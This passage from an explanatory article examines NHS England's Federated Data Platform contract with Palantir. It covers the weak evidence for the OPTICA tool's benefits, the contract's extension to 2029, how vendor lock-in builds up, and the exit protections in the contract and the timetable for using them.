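The Health Foundation (2026), a charity that studies health care, compared those trusts with trusts that didn't have the tool and found no meaningful difference in delays. Performance had been improving slowly before the trusts adopted OPTICA and continued to improve at about the same rate afterward. NHS England had showcased South Tyneside and Sunderland, where it claimed a 37 percent reduction in one measure of delay, but the Health Foundation found that performance there had become markedly worse.

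An invented example shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Hospitals with a new tool cut their delays from 100 days a month to 86, and hospitals without it do the same. The before-and-after comparison credits the tool with a 14 percent reduction. Subtracting the change at the other hospitals gives the tool's apparent effect:

(86 − 100) − (86 − 100) = 0.

The comparison can also mislead, because struggling hospitals may be the most eager to adopt a tool and might have done worse without it. The Health Foundation adds that OPTICA may help staff in ways the foundation's analysis didn't measure.

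NHS England conceded part of the point on June 6, when it added a note that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026) welcomed the note and reported that NHS England had also agreed to display it more prominently, plan the release of results for individual trusts, and make clear that hospitals write their own case studies without NHS England verifying them. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) reports that the regulator called one of the platform's figures misleading. The regulator's published statement is milder, though it says the regulator expects ministers to use accurate figures.

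Some of the measures would be weak even with a proper comparison group. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, told the MPs that hospitals can shorten a waiting list quickly by removing people who have died or already had treatment. Removing them is worthwhile, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone still on the list gets an operation sooner.

NHS England has hired Imperial College London to evaluate the platform independently, but it only awarded the contract in February 2026, and the final report is due in 2029. Ben Coleman, an MP on the committee, suspected that officials had already decided to keep Palantir. Bhayat denied it, and Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, thought the award had simply taken longer than planned. Whatever its cause, the delay makes the evaluation harder, because hospitals that haven't joined are the natural comparison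 group and 139 trusts were already using the platform by June.

### From a three-year term to a five-year one

NHS England committed to a three-year contract with Palantir from March 2024, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. The contract would have ended in March 2027 unless ministers extended it, though people often call that date a "break clause". NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it was leaving.

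Two parliamentary committees wanted the NHS to leave Palantir. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called reliance on the company an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to The Next Web's *UK committee urges break clause on Palantir’s £330M NHS data contract*. Doctors’ Association UK's *MPs’ warning over Palantir’s NHS contract welcomed* (2026) names the committee's report, *Rewiring the state*. The government replied that it was already working to reduce its reliance on any single supplier, in a statement quoted in Healthcare Management's *MPs urge Government to cancel Palantir's NHS contract*. The Health and Social Care Committee then wrote to the health minister, Preet Kaur Gill, urging the government to end its relationship with Palantir. Computer Weekly's *MPs call on NHS to scrap Palantir and its Federated Data Platform* lists the committee's reasons as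 public mistrust, doubtful benefits and the possibility of using other systems.

At the June hearing, Gill insisted, "We are not locked into Palantir." But the officials beside her could not say that a replacement would be ready by March 2027. The original procurement had taken more than 15 months, and the internal review of the contract was not due until early autumn.

In *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that James Frith, the new health innovation minister, wrote a letter blaming mistrust of Palantir for a rise in data opt-outs. About 60,000 more people had opted out in four months. But the national opt-out covers uses such as research and planning, and in June the National Data Guardian wrote that it did not apply to data on the platform. If so, these patients withdrew their records from medical research while Palantir continued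 to process them.

In early November the Financial Times reported the review's conclusion that it was impractical to replace Palantir within four months. On November 16, Frith told MPs that the contract would run to March 2029. *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) quotes him calling the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The new tender will start in the second half of 2027, favor open standards and leave more room for British technology. Foreign companies may bid, but Frith didn't say whether Palantir could. The government's main reason for the extension was continuity of care, according to *Palantir and the NHS*, a summary by the campaign group EveryDoctor.

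Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in Britain. Good Law Project called it a government "climbdown". Hegarty (2026), writing for Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, says the extension looks "disturbingly like" lock-in. Hegarty also quotes an email in which Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs how the company would use the extra time to position itself for future contracts.

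Foxglove's strongest argument rests on a contract term that requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after the contract ends (Hegarty, 2026, *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*). If that support covers running the whole platform, ministers could have let the contract lapse in March 2027 and kept the service going until March 2029, the same month the extension ends. The review would then have been wrong to ask about four months, because the NHS had about 28 months to find a replacement.

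The two routes would still have differed. Rob Thompson, the chief technology officer for the health department and NHS England, told MPs that leaving means pausing work on the old platform so that the new one can catch up. "The benefits will stop as we exit," he said. An extension lets hospitals keep adding tools, while bridging support presumably would not. That helps patients if the tools work, which NHS England hasn't yet shown. Adding tools also gives the NHS more to move in 2029.

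### How lock-in forms

Part of the problem is that the NHS bought an all-in-one system, Foundry. Organizations that assembled a platform from separate parts can replace one part at a time. Greater Manchester's health board built its platform this way, and Hennessy told MPs that it matches anything Palantir's does for a board. The city's hospitals, which have different needs, do use Palantir's. Hennessy agreed that the organizations that had the least technology beforehand run the greatest risk of getting stuck. Those organizations also seem to gain the most.

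If the NHS left, it would keep its common data model but not the Foundry software that hospitals' tools run on. Hennessy compared this to moving valuables to another bank but leaving behind the tools that made them. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, advised the MPs to get a guarantee that the model contains none of Palantir's intellectual property. He also pointed out that Palantir will have learned a great deal about how the NHS works that rivals in the next tender won't know.

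Each new tool makes leaving harder. Suppose a hospital adds one tool a month, and each would take 20 days of work to rebuild on another platform. Suppose also that a rival platform would save the hospital 240 days of work a year, or 1,200 days over a five-year contract. After five years of adding tools, the hospital would need 1,200 days to rebuild them, which would cancel out the savings.

| When the hospital switches | Tools to rebuild | Days to rebuild them | Net gain over five years |
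|---|---|---|---|
| After three years | 36 | 720 | 480 days |
| After five years | 60 | 1,200 | None |

The rival is equally good in both rows, and nobody at the hospital or the supplier has done anything improper. The same thing happens with payroll software, so the supplier's defense background doesn't affect the arithmetic. A hospital can slow the process by keeping a written specification of each tool, so that a new engineer can rebuild it without first working out what it does.

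An agency needs staff to check a system or leave its supplier, and the NHS is losing them. NHS England lists its in-house skills among the protections against lock-in, but Bhayat accepted that the regional boards and NHS England would have fewer people. Hennessy said that a failure to develop the workforce had left the NHS too reliant on its suppliers' skills.

### When the buyer puts it in writing

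Purchasing rules let a buyer cite its dependence on a supplier as a reason not to look for another. Britain's defense ministry did this when it claimed that switching from Palantir would cause disproportionate difficulty. British law lets a buyer skip a competition for this reason if a new supplier's product would be incompatible with what the buyer already has. The claim may well be true, particularly for an army in the middle of an operation. But a ministry that makes it also concedes that it didn't secure a practical way to change suppliers when it first bought the software.

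American agencies can reach the same result by other means, such as the IRS's 2025 follow-on agreement and the State Department's limited-source case. The Department of Homeland Security's single-award agreement lets its offices order from Palantir much as IRS offices do. These arrangements save months of paperwork, and the government may get a better price by buying in bulk. They are weaker evidence of lock-in than the British claim, since an agency may return to a supplier because it likes the product.

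Officials could make such justifications easier to check by estimating what switching suppliers would cost and listing what they have done to reduce that cost since the last purchase. If the estimate rises with each renewal, the agency is becoming more dependent on its supplier.

### Buyers that left or refused

Some customers have left Palantir. Gill told MPs that the British government had recently stopped using the company's software for Homes for Ukraine, the scheme that matched refugees with hosts. New York City's public hospitals decided not to renew their contract. Swiss authorities turned the company down before buying anything, so they had no records to move or staff to retrain. Several English hospitals dropped their pilots before the national contract began.

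These cases show that a public body can do without Palantir. They are a weaker guide to how hard leaving would be for the NHS, because the buyers either refused early or left systems much smaller than a national platform. The NHS also runs vaccination programs on Foundry, including those for Covid and flu, so any gap in the service could delay vaccinations.

### The exit terms and the calendar

NHS England's contract does contain protections against lock-in, and several of them are good. The difficulty is how long it takes to use them.

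| Protection | What it offers | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Short first term | Ministers must decide whether to continue | Finding a replacement took longer than the review left |
| NHS ownership of the data model | A new supplier can reuse the definitions | Tools built on Foundry need rebuilding |
| Export of data at any time | Records can move to another system | The staff's working methods don't move with them |
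| "Solution Exchange" for other companies' tools | Hospitals aren't limited to Palantir's own tools | Shadbolt doubts that it yet allows real competition |
| Up to 24 months of bridging support | The service can continue during a handover | Palantir remains the supplier for longer |

The new timetable is tight, because the tender should take 18 months. If it starts in July 2027, it would finish around January 2029, two months before the contract ends. Starting after September 2027 would mean finishing after the contract has ended. Thompson told MPs that moving from one supplier to another takes between one and three years, usually with the handover and the tender running side by side. But Thompson said the NHS can't work out the details of the move until it knows who has won.

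The NHS will therefore probably need Palantir's bridging support after March 2029. If it used all 24 months, Palantir would stay until March 2031, when the contract would have ended if ministers had used every extension. Ministers could shorten the bridging period by starting the tender earlier. Good Law Project reports that the transition begins in January 2027, and some of the preparation could happen then. The group also wants the government to help hospitals choose other systems now.

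NHS England's deadline for every provider to join is the end of the 2028/29 financial year, the same month Palantir's contract ends, which makes it harder to leave the company. Bhayat told MPs that the deadline is not a mandate and that hospitals with better tools of their own may keep them, and Gill agreed to look at the plan again. Unless NHS England changes the date, it will ask the last hospitals to move onto Foundry just as it prepares to move the others off.
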